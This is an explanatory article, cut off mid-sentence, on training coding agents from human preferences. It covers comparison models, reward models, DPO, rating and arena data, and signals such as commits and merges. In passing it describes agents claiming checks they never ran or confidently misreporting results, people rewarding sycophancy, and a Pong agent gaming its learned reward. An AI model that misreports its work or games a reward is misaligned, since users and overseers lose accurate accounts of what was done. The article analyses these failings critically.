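# Learning from human preferences over agentic coding behaviour: what the preferences capture and where they mislead

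## What it means to prefer one agent run over another

A coding agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the login bug", and works on a software project until it has something to hand back. A language model chooses each step. The companies that make these agents train the model partly on automatic checks of its code and partly on human preferences, which are records of which piece of work people liked better. Researchers first used human preferences at scale to train models on simulated robot tasks and video games, then to train chat assistants. It was fairly clear what a person was judging in a two-second clip of a robot, but it is much less clear when the work took several hundred steps, most of which nobody watched.

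### What a coding agent does

The model only writes text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, carries out the actions specified in that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of available tools and some standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to do something on the computer, such as list a directory, run a command or edit a file. After a tool call, the harness executes the request, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This continues, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a message, which may be an answer or a question. Control then returns to the user.

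Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, uses the request "fix the failing tests" as an example. (Tests are small programs that check the code and report pass or fail.) The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

A run is the full record of an agent's work on a request: the messages, the tool calls, their outputs, the edits and the final report. Research papers usually call it a trajectory. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine. A segment is the part of a run from one user message to the point where the agent stops and returns control to the user. If an agent stops to ask a question, gets an answer and then finishes the job, the run has two segments.

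The user often wants the edited code, as Bolin points out, and the closing message only announces it. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the handover from the user's side. The agent returns a new web page button that should work, and the user then checks it by hand, which is around when people form most judgments of a run.

### Four things to judge

The judge, meaning whoever evaluates a run, may be reacting to whether the resulting code does what the user wanted and whether another programmer could work with it. Or the judge may be reacting to how the agent worked, such as whether it read the relevant files or guessed at their contents, and whether it changed course after a failure or repeated the same failing command. The finished code often doesn't show these differences. The judge may also be reacting to the final report, which can be accurate or can claim checks that never took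 place. Finally, the judge may be reacting to how the agent dealt with the user, including what questions it asked, whether it kept to the scope of the request, and whether it sought permission before doing something hard to undo.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) took conversations between senior software engineers and a coding assistant and used a model to sort the engineers' complaints into six kinds: faulty implementation, misunderstanding, omission, action beyond the request, inefficiency and poor communication. The team also wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for checking a run, that deliberately separates conduct from correctness. If an agent fails to fix the bug but verifies what it can, stays within scope and describes the outcome honestly, the model that applies the rubric should deduct little or nothing, because other benchmarks already measure correctness.

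An agent's interactions with the user are hard to score because the right amount of asking depends on the situation. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how code agents handle ambiguous requests, criticizes agents that ask their questions one at a time, and recommends that agents adjust between asking everything and asking only what is critical. The need for permission also varies. An edit that the user never approved is routine in Claude Code's "accept edits" mode but would overstep the agent's permissions in manual mode, where it has to ask first.

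### Two runs at one request

In an invented example, a web shop sends order confirmations through background jobs. When a job fails partway, the system restarts it from the beginning, so some customers get the same email twice. The developer asks the agent to stop retried jobs from sending duplicate emails. Two runs on that request follow.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Resulting code | Sets a flag in the program's memory once the email has gone out; a retry checks the flag | Stores a key for each email in the database; a retry looks for the key |
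| Way of working | Edits one file and runs the tests, which all pass | Reads the retry code, makes the change and runs the tests; one fails |
| Final report | States confidently that the problem is fixed and all tests pass | Describes the change and states plainly that one unrelated test fails |
| Dealings with the user | No contact before the report | Asks one question: may it add a table to the database? |

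Run A's fix fails when the program restarts. The flag is stored in memory, which a restart wipes, so a job that resumes afterwards sends its email again. The tests don't cover this case because they retry the job without a restart. Run B's key survives a restart. The test that fails in run B checks date formatting and is flaky, meaning it passes on some executions and fails on others regardless of the email code. It happened to pass during run A.

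A judge who reads only the two closing messages could reasonably choose run A, which has the cleaner result and never interrupted anyone, but one who reads the code and thinks about restarts will choose run B. Some developers will agree that run B has the better code but still resent being interrupted with a question.

### What a preference is

A preference is a judgment that one run is better than another run at the same request. It belongs to a particular judge and rests on whatever that judge looked at. It is also relative. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on learning from human feedback, stresses that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives on show. Set run A beside a run that switches off all confirmation emails, and a careful judge will prefer run A, broken as it is. (People also react to single runs, with ratings or complaints;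 those are judgments against a standard that nobody has written down.)

Unlike a preference, a test result is the same for every reader, needs no second run for comparison, and concerns only the final code. If the agent's makers used a test-based reward (a training score computed by running the tests) and required every test to pass, run A would get 1 and run B would get 0.

Users write instructions before the work, when they do not yet know everything the task involves. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, analysed 100 records of people working with agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Their running example resembles the email example. Checkout keeps timing out, so the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through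 and only the response was lost, so an agent that follows the instruction literally charges customers twice. The user did not ask for customers to be charged only once because they did not know this was at risk. Judges give their preferences after the work, so they can take such missing requirements into account if they notice them.

There is some evidence that people also express what they want better by choosing than by describing it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found, in an economics experiment unrelated to code, that as few as two choices predicted what a person wanted as well as their written prompt did. An agent that has learned common preferences should therefore need fewer instructions, and OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* promises users that they can skip long ones on style. But learned preferences cannot replace every instruction. *PersonaCodeBench*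 (2026), a benchmark that simulates users with varied working habits, includes users who like the agent to work independently, and its rules state that this preference does not by itself permit the agent to touch protected files.

A preference also does not measure the user's long-term interest. A developer may sincerely prefer run A on Friday afternoon and find a mailbox full of complaints on Monday. The Qwen Team accounts for this gap by having its annotation model record the user's reaction in one field and whether the work deserved it in another. In one calibration example, a user glances at the first line of a function, says it looks fine and moves on, but the function contains an infinite loop. The label is "positive" and "unreasonable", and the team's rules bar such cases from use as good examples. Lambert mentions a related gap, sycophancy, in which people reward a model for flattering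 them or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth.

### From comparisons to a score

Training needs numbers, so people's comparisons have to be converted into them. The standard method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. The researchers chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, though it was unclear how anyone would write a formula for that behaviour.

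The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It supposes that each item, here each run, has a hidden score R, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often judges choose one over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If run A scores 0.4 and run B scores 1.5, the gap R(A) − R(B) is −1.1, and the probability that a judge prefers run A is 1/(1 + exp(1.1)), or about 25%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives the higher-scoring run about 90%. Because only the gap matters, scores of 100.4 and 101.5 also give 25%, and a single score means nothing by itself. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

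The model makes assumptions that don't fit coding runs well. It combines all four things a judge may care about into one number, so run B's sturdier code and its unwelcome question count toward the same score. A predicted 25% chance that a judge prefers run A could mean that every judge wavers, or that a quarter of the judges firmly prefer run A and the rest firmly prefer run B. Judges also make mistakes, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming that one answer in ten is random. This caps the predicted probability at 95%.

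### Training with a reward model, or without one

Nobody knows the hidden scores, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate them. The reward model takes a request and a run and outputs a single number. Developers train it on pairs of runs that people have judged, and its loss on each pair is −log of the probability it gave to the judge's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.29 if the judge picks run B. If the judge picks run A, the loss is 1.39 and training moves the two scores closer together. After many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score runs that no person has looked at.

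Reinforcement learning then uses those scores to train the agent's model. The model attempts many requests, the reward model scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. With enough repetition, the agent learns to produce the sturdy fixes people prefer, if the reward model has captured that preference correctly, which it may not have. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the ball in play endlessly.

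For language models, the usual recipe includes a further safeguard, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers first fine-tune the model on good examples, then fit the reward model, then run reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, known as the reference model. Training maximises the average score minus β times the drift, where β sets how strict the penalty is. The penalty is needed because the reward model has only seen work like the reference model's, and its scores become unreliable on work that is very different.

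Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward, the best model under the drift penalty has a known form: it takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by exp(R/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, this means that any model implies a score for each answer:

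R = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the reference model) + a term that depends only on the request

Two runs on the same request share the last term, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap. The remaining terms contain only probabilities that the developers can compute, so they can train the model directly on the comparisons. If β = 0.1 and training has made run B about 150 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and run A about 1/400 as probable, the logarithms of these ratios are about 5 and −6. The gap is then about 0.1 × (5 − (−6)) = 1.1, which implies the same 75% for run B as before. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred run and lowers that of the other, most strongly where the implied scores put the two runs in the wrong order.

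DPO is simpler and needs less compute, and it matched or beat the older method when Rafailov and colleagues tested it on summaries, short dialogues and the tone of generated text. Those outputs were single pieces of writing from models of at most 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very different from a run with a hundred tool calls. Basic DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas reinforcement learning keeps generating new attempts.

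### Why ask people when code can be tested

Summaries and chat replies have no test suite, so developers of models that write them had little choice but to ask people to judge the output. Code can be tested, but when OpenAI (2025) introduced codex-1, the model behind an early version of Codex, it described using reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train the model to match "human style and PR preferences" as well as to follow instructions precisely and run tests until they pass. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before it enters the shared code.

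The Qwen Team goes beyond tests because, in its words, tests "cover only a thin layer of intent". Tests check the finished code against the cases somebody thought to write down. They don't check whether the agent read the logs, told the truth in its report or should have asked first. Preferences can cover all of this, and they suit goals that people can recognise but can't specify, which was the original argument for them in 2017.

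It is less certain how much preferences capture. According to Lambert, a core intuition behind preference data is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The Qwen Team thinks this is reversing for coding agents, and that reliable checking has become the harder task. The email example suggests that both are right about different parts of a run. A developer can see in seconds that the agent in run B asked a sensible question and reported a failing test. To see that run A's flag will not survive a restart, the developer has to know how the jobs run and think for some minutes, which is perhaps as much work as writing the fix would have been. A judge who skips that work will still record a preference.

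## Ratings, comparisons and votes

People who build coding agents collect several forms of explicit feedback, meaning judgments that a person knowingly gives. The judge answers a different question in each form. For a star rating, the judge scores a single run against whatever standard they have in mind. In a blind comparison, two agents with hidden names work on the same request and the judge picks one. Some platforms have people vote between two working apps, which they judge mostly by clicking through the finished programs. Paid experts compare two runs and write down their reasons.

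The duplicate-email example shows how much the form of feedback can matter. A developer who reads only run A's confident report might well give it five stars, since nothing on the screen suggests that a better fix exists. A developer who also sees run B has at least some reason to question run A's in-memory flag. A vote on the two working shops would probably be close to random, because both send one email per order until something restarts. An expert asked to give a reason would probably have to read the code.

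### Stars after each segment

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, collected star ratings from users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent with a web interface. They call their method PULSE. Whenever a segment of work ended, the chat window showed the words "rate the agent's performance" and five stars. The researchers chose that moment so that users would have one specific, just-finished piece of work in mind, but it also meant that users rated the agent just after reading its own account of that work. In a screenshot in the paper, the stars sit directly beneath a closing message that calls a new login system thoroughly tested and "production-ready".

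The study covered more than 36,000 sessions (whole conversations, each with one or more segments) by about 15,000 users who had agreed to data collection. Most were fixing bugs or writing programs from scratch, and the median session contained 10 user messages. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, leaving 1,747 rated sessions from nearly 1,000 people, with a mean rating of 4.07 out of 5. Where a user had rated several segments of a session, the researchers averaged the ratings.

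The mean rating of 4.07 is hard to interpret, since one user's four stars may be another's three. Only about one rater in eight rated more than one session, so the researchers could do little to correct for generous and harsh raters. A mean that close to the top of the scale also leaves limited room for a better agent to score higher.

The 5% who rate could also differ from the 95% who don't. Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on 15 features, and the only sizeable difference was that rated sessions contained more user messages (rank-biserial correlation of 0.32). Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen rated session has more messages than a randomly chosen unrated one about 66% of the time and fewer about 34% of the time, and the correlation is the difference between these two figures. The other differences were around 0.1 or smaller, and the researchers infer that users who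 don't rate likely run into similar problems. That is plausible, but the ratings those users would have given are unknown.

Ratings were only weakly related to what happened to the code. They were slightly higher in sessions where the agent pushed code to the project's shared repository (r = 0.117), but pushes account for only about 1.4% of the variation in ratings. Low ratings did reflect real problems. When the researchers read 20 low-rated sessions, they found failed tests, missing dependencies, repeated server errors, and users who grew more frustrated as repeated repairs failed.

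### Estimating from a few ratings

Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the missing ratings from the 15 features: the mood and number of the user's messages, the type of task, seven kinds of agent failure (such as misunderstanding the request or testing too little) and five actions in the version-control tool git. A language model, GPT-5 mini, labelled the mood, task type and failures. The researchers prompted it to look for evidence of failures in the user's messages, so a bug that the user never noticed would usually be missing from the features.

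The best predictor was a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with the users' ratings and were off by about one star on average. Three large language models also read complete sessions and guessed the user's satisfaction. They did worse, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.23 and average errors of 1.7 to 2.05 stars. Their guesses tended to be lower than the users' ratings, and OpenAI's o3 rarely gave five stars. The ratings alone don't show whether the users were too generous or the model judges too harsh.

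The researchers wanted the predictions for A/B tests, in which each new conversation gets one of two versions of the agent at random. A correlation of 0.29 is too low to trust for a single session. An average over thousands of sessions can still help, provided that the real ratings correct it. For each version, the estimate is:

estimated mean = mean of real ratings + λ × (mean prediction on unrated sessions − mean prediction on rated sessions)

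Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose 150 rated sessions with version X average 4.10 stars. The model predicts an average of 4.20 for those sessions but 4.00 for 3,000 unrated ones, which suggests that the rated sessions went better than usual. With λ = 0.5, the estimate drops to 4.10 + 0.5 × (4.00 − 4.20) = 4.00. Version Y's ratings average 3.90, and the model predicts averages of 3.95 for its rated sessions and 4.05 for its unrated ones. Its estimate therefore rises to 3.95, which cuts version X's lead from 0.20 stars to 0.05.

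The factor λ sets how much weight the predictions get. The researchers compute it from how closely the predictions follow the real ratings, and at λ = 0 the estimate is the mean of those ratings. A model that always predicts half a star too high does not bias the estimate, because the extra half star appears in both averages of the predictions and cancels out. But the method assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same distribution, and the difference in message counts casts some doubt on that. If pleasantly surprised users are more likely to leave a rating, the real ratings come from a skewed group, and the formula cannot correct for that.

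Across four A/B tests, adding the predictions narrowed the 95% confidence intervals by 39.5% on average, with reductions ranging from about 6% to 69%. Satisfaction was about 5 to 6% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 7 to 8% higher than with GPT-5. Showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by about 3%. The plan result and the comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet were statistically significant only when the predictions were included.

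The average narrowing is much larger than the predictor's accuracy would suggest. With about twenty unrated sessions for each rated one, the interval's width should be multiplied by roughly √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between predicted and real ratings. A correlation of 0.29 then narrows the interval by about 4%, and a 40% narrowing takes a correlation of about 0.8. Chen and colleagues attribute the uneven narrowing across tests to how well the model explained the sessions in each one. Another possible explanation is that the same ratings were used to train the random forest and to correct its predictions. That would make the intervals too narrow, because a random forest reproduces its training data far better than it predicts new data. The GPT-5 result was significant on the real ratings alone, so it doesn't depend on the narrower intervals.

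### Choosing between two

In a comparison, it no longer matters how each judge uses a star scale, but someone has to pay for two pieces of work and the judge has to look at both. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for the code editor VS Code that keeps the judge's work close to a minimum. It shows two completions (suggestions for the code at the cursor), one above the other, each from a different model. The user presses Tab to accept the upper one or Shift+Tab to accept the lower, or keeps typing if neither appeals. Each acceptance counts as a vote. The extension randomises the order and holds back the faster completion until the slower one is ready, so that speed does not sway the choice.

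In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, about one for every 390 suggestions served. The median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared. Chi and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to rank ten models. Their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chat answers, but only between −0.15 and 0.10 with three static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. These correlations are rough because each is based on at most ten models. The votes also concern snippets that a person can understand in seconds, so they provide little evidence about whether people can judge a run of a hundred steps.

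Cognition, the company behind the Windsurf code editor, applied the idea to whole runs. Its *Wave 14* (2026) introduced Arena Mode, in which two agents with hidden names work side by side on the user's own project. The user can send follow-up messages to both or steer each in a different direction, and then picks a winner. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reports that users cast 40,000 votes in a week, partly because the comparisons were free at first.

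Arena Mode differs from Copilot Arena in how it treats speed. Users can vote as soon as one agent finishes, so they are partly deciding whether the first result is good enough that they needn't wait for the second. Fast models did well under this rule. Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting beat the same model on medium. A product manager at Cognition concluded that "the people want speed". Cognition's own fast model, SWE-1.5, also ranked well, which the company admits looks awkward. It had not published breakdowns of tasks and users that would let outsiders check how far speed explains the rankings.

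Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026) gives final results as of 30 June 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 first at 1,098 Elo points and Grok Code Fast 1 at 911. On the usual Elo scale, a 187-point gap means the higher-ranked model wins about 75% of battles between the two. Some of the lower-ranked model's wins probably come from tasks where it did better or finished sooner.

SWE-Arena's *SWE-Agent-Arena* also runs blind comparisons between coding agents and shows voters the code changes. But the agents work in isolated folders, so voters do not have to keep working with the winner's code.

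### Voting on a working app

LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* introduced Code Arena, a website where people compare web apps built by two models without knowing which models built them. (LMArena, which also ran Chatbot Arena, has since shortened its name to Arena.) Someone submits a request such as "Build a markdown editor with dark mode". Each model plans the work, creates and edits files through tool calls, and revises the result over several steps. The judge then tries out both apps live on the site and votes.

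LMArena lists three criteria:

- functionality, or whether the app does what it is supposed to do
- usability, or whether it is clear, responsive and intuitive
- fidelity, or whether it matches the requested design or behaviour

It also mentions taste and aesthetics. A judge who weighs all of this in one choice can prefer a page with a broken button because its layout is more attractive.

Judges who try the app can notice faults they would have missed in the code, such as a menu that covers the text. They can also open the source code, but someone who only uses the app won't learn how it stores data or what happens after a crash. This mattered less when the apps were simple web pages. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records that Code Arena added databases, user logins and deployment in July 2026. These additions created more places where faults can go unnoticed.

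Votes from different interfaces are not interchangeable either. When LMArena opened Code Arena, it started a new leaderboard without any votes from its predecessor, WebDev Arena, because people had cast them under a different scoring system and in a different environment.

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach and executes the generated code to get more reliable human preferences. Judges who see code run don't have to guess what it does, but only in the cases they think to try, a weakness that tests share.

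### Ranking agents without pairs

Arena dropped pairwise votes for Agent Arena, its newer leaderboard of agents, launched in June 2026. It assigns one model at random to each session and records an outcome, such as whether the user confirmed success. It then compares each model's average with the average over an even mix of all the models. If users confirmed success in 66% of one model's sessions and in 60% across the mix (invented numbers), the model's "net improvement" would be 6 points. Random assignment should spread easy tasks and patient users evenly among the models, and users don't have to review two runs. By 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 1,793,983 sessions with 49 models, and Claude Opus 5 led with a net improvement of 12.19%.

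That headline figure averages five signals, only one of which is fully explicit feedback. Users can click approve or disapprove on every turn, and their last click on a task decides whether it counts as a success. Arena takes two more signals from the wording of users' messages: whether praise outnumbers complaints, and how well the agent responds to corrections. The other two concern command-line errors and calls to tools that do not exist. The ranking also covers tasks other than coding, since writing and debugging code made up about 26% of tasks in one week that Arena analysed.

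Arena has already redefined two of the signals. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the steerability score originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and one that got things right the first time earned nothing. Since 30 September 2026 the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge. On 12 October Arena replaced its measure of recovery from command-line errors with one that counts errors per command, and reported that many models had shifted in the ranking. They shifted because the measure had changed, not because users had behaved differently.

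### Paid comparisons and open data

The judges so far have been volunteers or customers. Copilot Arena's users, for example, got free access to the models but no pay. Companies that train agents can also hire programmers to compare runs and explain their choices. The explanations are useful because a judge who only votes for run B could be voting for its database key, its honest report or its question. Companies can also choose the tasks, pay someone to read a long run that no volunteer would finish, and give the same pair of runs to several experts to see how often they agree.

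Little about this work is public. OpenAI, for instance, did not explain who supplied the preferences behind codex-1. Without the experts' instructions, their rates of agreement or a sample of their comparisons, outsiders can't check whether paid experts judge agent runs better than ordinary users do. The experts may well judge better, since they have time to read the code, but this is an inference from how the work is set up.

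Even the unpaid data is only partly open. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* builds its example ranking from a public set of about 140,000 human preferences, but these are votes on chat answers. Chi and colleagues released a small, hand-checked set of paired completions with the surrounding code. Chen and colleagues withheld the code from their OpenHands sessions for privacy reasons and promised anonymised features instead. None of these releases contains an expert's reasoned comparison of two whole coding runs. Such comparisons are awkward to publish, even for a willing company, because a run on a real project includes parts of that project's code.

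### Cost, coverage and stake

| Form | Who answers | Stake in the code | Cost of a judgment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars after a segment | The few users who bother | Usually high, since it is their own work | One run and a click | Any task users bring |
| Blind choice in the editor | Developers at work | High, since they keep the winner's code | Two runs or completions, and a look at both | Whatever those developers are working on |
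| Vote on working apps | Visitors to a public website | Usually low | Two builds and some time trying them | Mostly new web apps |
| Paid comparison with reasons | Hired programmers | Low | Two runs and an expert's time | Whatever the buyer chooses |

Having a stake in the code both helps and hinders a rater's judgment. The developer who will maintain the web shop has good reason to look for the restart bug and may already know that the background jobs restart. But the developer also has other work to do, and the Arena Mode results suggest that many people take the first result that seems adequate. A paid expert has time to study both runs but has to guess what the shop's owner would want, including whether the owner would have welcomed a question about the database.

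Star ratings are cheap enough to collect on every segment, but PULSE got them for only one session in twenty. A blind choice at least doubles the computing bill, and paid comparisons add an expert's wages, so neither is likely to cover more than a small share of an agent's daily runs. In the remaining runs, users don't rate or vote, but they still keep, change or discard the code.

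## Signals taken from what developers do

Keeping, changing and discarding code are implicit signals, so someone has to infer a judgment from them. They require no extra effort from users, and the product often records them anyway. The inference is the weak point, because a developer could delete code for many reasons, whereas a user who gives a star rating is at least answering a question about the agent's work.

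An implicit signal also lacks a second run to compare with the first, which a preference needs. Developers who keep the agent's code are instead comparing it with writing the code themselves, asking the agent again or going without. A developer with a deadline will therefore keep code that they would reject if they had more time.

The table's rows are ordered by stage, from the first edit to the code's inclusion in the shared project. The cases in the last column are invented, and some reuse the earlier example of the web shop with duplicate emails.

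| Signal | What happened | What one has to infer | A case where that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted edit | The user approved an edit or command that the agent proposed | The user read it and agreed with it | It was the fortieth prompt of the morning, and the user pressed the key from habit |
| Persisting edit | The edit was still in the file hours or days later | The user would have removed bad code by then | Nobody has opened the file since |
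| Dissatisfied follow-up | The user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or complained | The last segment was poor | The agent did what the user asked, and the user then realised it was the wrong request |
| Interruption | The user stopped the agent partway | The agent was on the wrong track | The user remembered a detail and wanted to add it |
| Revert | The user undid a change, or told the agent to | The change was bad | The shop moved its emails to an outside service, so the developer deleted run B's sound code |
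| Commit | The user saved the change in the project's history | The change was good enough to keep | The developer saved half-finished work overnight |
| Merged pull request | A reviewer let the change into the shared code | The agent did good work | The developer had repaired the code first |
| Code survival | Some share of a segment's lines remained in the merged change | People keep good lines and remove bad ones | All of run A's lines remain, because nobody thought about restarts |

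### Approval from habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users in manual mode accept 93% of permission prompts for commands and edits, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports 97% (Anthropic, 2026). But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. To find out how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more prompts, which suggests that habit was part of the problem.

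The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose database is at risk. Anthropic also published the study to support auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check. Even so, a single approval seems to be very weak evidence that a command is harmless. Suppose users approve 98% of harmless commands (an invented figure) and 86.4% of dangerous ones, as the testers did. An approval then multiplies the odds that the command was harmless by 0.98/0.864, or about 1.13. A refusal divides those odds by about 7, but refusals are rare.

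A permission prompt also comes before there is any result to judge. A user who approves a test command is only letting the agent run the tests, so the approval doesn't show what the user thinks of the code. These prompts are becoming less common. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started in a mode that skips them, and in August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

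### Complaints and interruptions

A user's next message often contains a reaction to the work, but not every reaction is a criticism. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, sorted the follow-up messages of OpenHands users into kinds:

- a correction, where the agent understood the goal but got a detail wrong
- a clarification, where the user explains again what they meant
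- a change of direction, where the user adds a requirement or asks for something new
- a request to commit, push or merge the work
- a concern that the agent is slow or is doing too much
- frustration
- a request to remove or undo something
- any other concern

OpenAI's o3 language model applied the labels without seeing what later became of the code, so Wang and colleagues could check the labels against that outcome. Success was 13 percentage points less common when the user had asked the agent to remove or undo something. It was 3 points less common after a correction, but that difference was not statistically significant. Frustration made no measurable difference, possibly because frustrated users often keep going until the agent gets the code right and then merge it. Their complaint was still a fair judgment of the segment that annoyed them, but the outcome doesn't reflect it.

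The largest public record of such reactions is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collects sessions from developers who work in public repositories and have installed a tool that logs their conversations with coding agents. The snapshot with data up to 4 September 2026 holds about 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories. According to the project's website, *Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* (2026), users responded with a correction, a rejection or a report of a failure in 45.7% of the Claude Code prompt turns analysed, or 50.2% if interruptions are included. The agent asked for clarification in only 3.4%.

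A model judge in the same study gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, so it would be a mistake to conclude that almost half of the work was bad. The most common type of user, found in 39.2% of sessions, was the "expert nitpicker", Baumann and colleagues' term for someone who has a stable goal and corrects the details. One such user asked for a short random identifier in a name, then told the agent not to create a separate function for it, then had it change a default value. Each request brought the work closer to what the user wanted. In another session, a user complained about a sluggish animation and the agent adjusted the wrong setting. The user pointed this out, and the session ended without a commit. A developer of agents who only counts corrections would rate the nitpicker's session as worse than the failed one.

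Interruptions are rarer, at 4.5% of turns, and harder to interpret. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success scores and often found that the user had stopped the agent before it delivered anything useful. Such a run leaves no finished code or final report from which to judge whether the user was right to stop it.

These rates describe early adopters who agreed to make their sessions public, and about 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code. Model judges supplied the labels for pushback and success. The researchers checked these labels against human experts' labels, but warn that the judges make mistakes.

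### What reaches a commit

In the same snapshot, 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in the users' commits. Agents rewrote about 8% of the code, often because the user had objected to it, and users decided not to commit nearly 30%.

Some of that code was probably useful anyway. A developer who asks for a script to reproduce a bug will delete the script once the bug is fixed, and developers sometimes try a design to rule it out. Commits also don't show how well an agent does work other than writing code. In a quarter of sessions, the human wrote all of the committed code while the agent explained existing code, helped with debugging or handled git.

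A high share of committed agent output can also be misleading. Users committed 65.0% of the agent's output in what Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding, where agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% when users and agents wrote the code together. The agents may have understood the vibe-coding users better, or those users may have checked less. Baumann and colleagues leave both explanations open, but the vibe-coded commits also introduced more security vulnerabilities per line, which is consistent with less checking.

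### What a merge hides

A merged pull request looks like stronger evidence, since someone accepted the change into the shared code. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests that GitHub's Copilot agent opened between August and November 2025. They came from 1,602 public repositories, each with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks).

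Sohail and colleagues count a pull request as having no human intervention if nobody wrote a comment addressed to @copilot, which would start a new segment. This was true of 58% of the pull requests. Developers merged 62% of these, but in 38% of the merged ones a developer had added commits of their own. That leaves about 1,700 pull requests, or 22% of the total, that developers merged without asking the agent for more work or adding commits themselves.

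The researchers read 20 pull requests closely, and several show that the decision to merge can differ from a judgment of the agent's work. In one, the developer added a missing function and removed a redundant line before merging, so the merge partly reflects the developer's own work. In another, the developer closed Copilot's pull request, then opened a new one with all of Copilot's commits plus one more. A system that learns from merges would record a rejection, although the developer had reused everything the agent wrote. A third pull request was not merged because the team concluded that the package it dealt with was obsolete.

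One developer assigned the same issue to Copilot three times. The agent made the same naming mistake each time, and the developer merged the third attempt after correcting the mistake again. Labelling attempts by whether they were merged marks the third as a success and the first two as failures, though all three contained the mistake.

Merges and complaints can also conflict as signals. Developers merged 78% of the pull requests in which they had intervened, compared with 62% of the others, probably because they spend time on changes they want. If a training system counted every intervention as a failure and every merge as a success, it would give contradictory labels to 2,496 pull requests, a third of the total. Many interventions weren't complaints. In the 20 cases, the most common kinds were suggestions for a different design and requirements that the original issue had left out.

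### Tracing a merge back to a segment

A pull request can contain the work of several segments, and a merge label gives all of them the same credit. Suppose the agent writes a poor fix in one segment, replaces it in the next after the user complains, and updates the documentation in a third. If a reviewer merges the result, all three segments count as successes, including the first, whose code was deleted.

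Wang and colleagues trace each pull request to its commits, and each commit to the segment that produced it. Git gives every commit an identifier, a long string of letters and digits. When an agent creates a commit, git prints a short form of the identifier and a summary of the changed files, and this output becomes part of the run. They search the runs for these messages and look up the identifiers in the pull request's list of commits. They don't count a mere mention of a commit, because the agent may be reading about someone else's work. If the evidence is ambiguous, they leave the segment unlabelled.

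They then break each commit into individual lines and look for the same lines in the final merged change. To match, a line needs the same file, the same type of change and the same text, apart from minor formatting. The code survival of a segment is:

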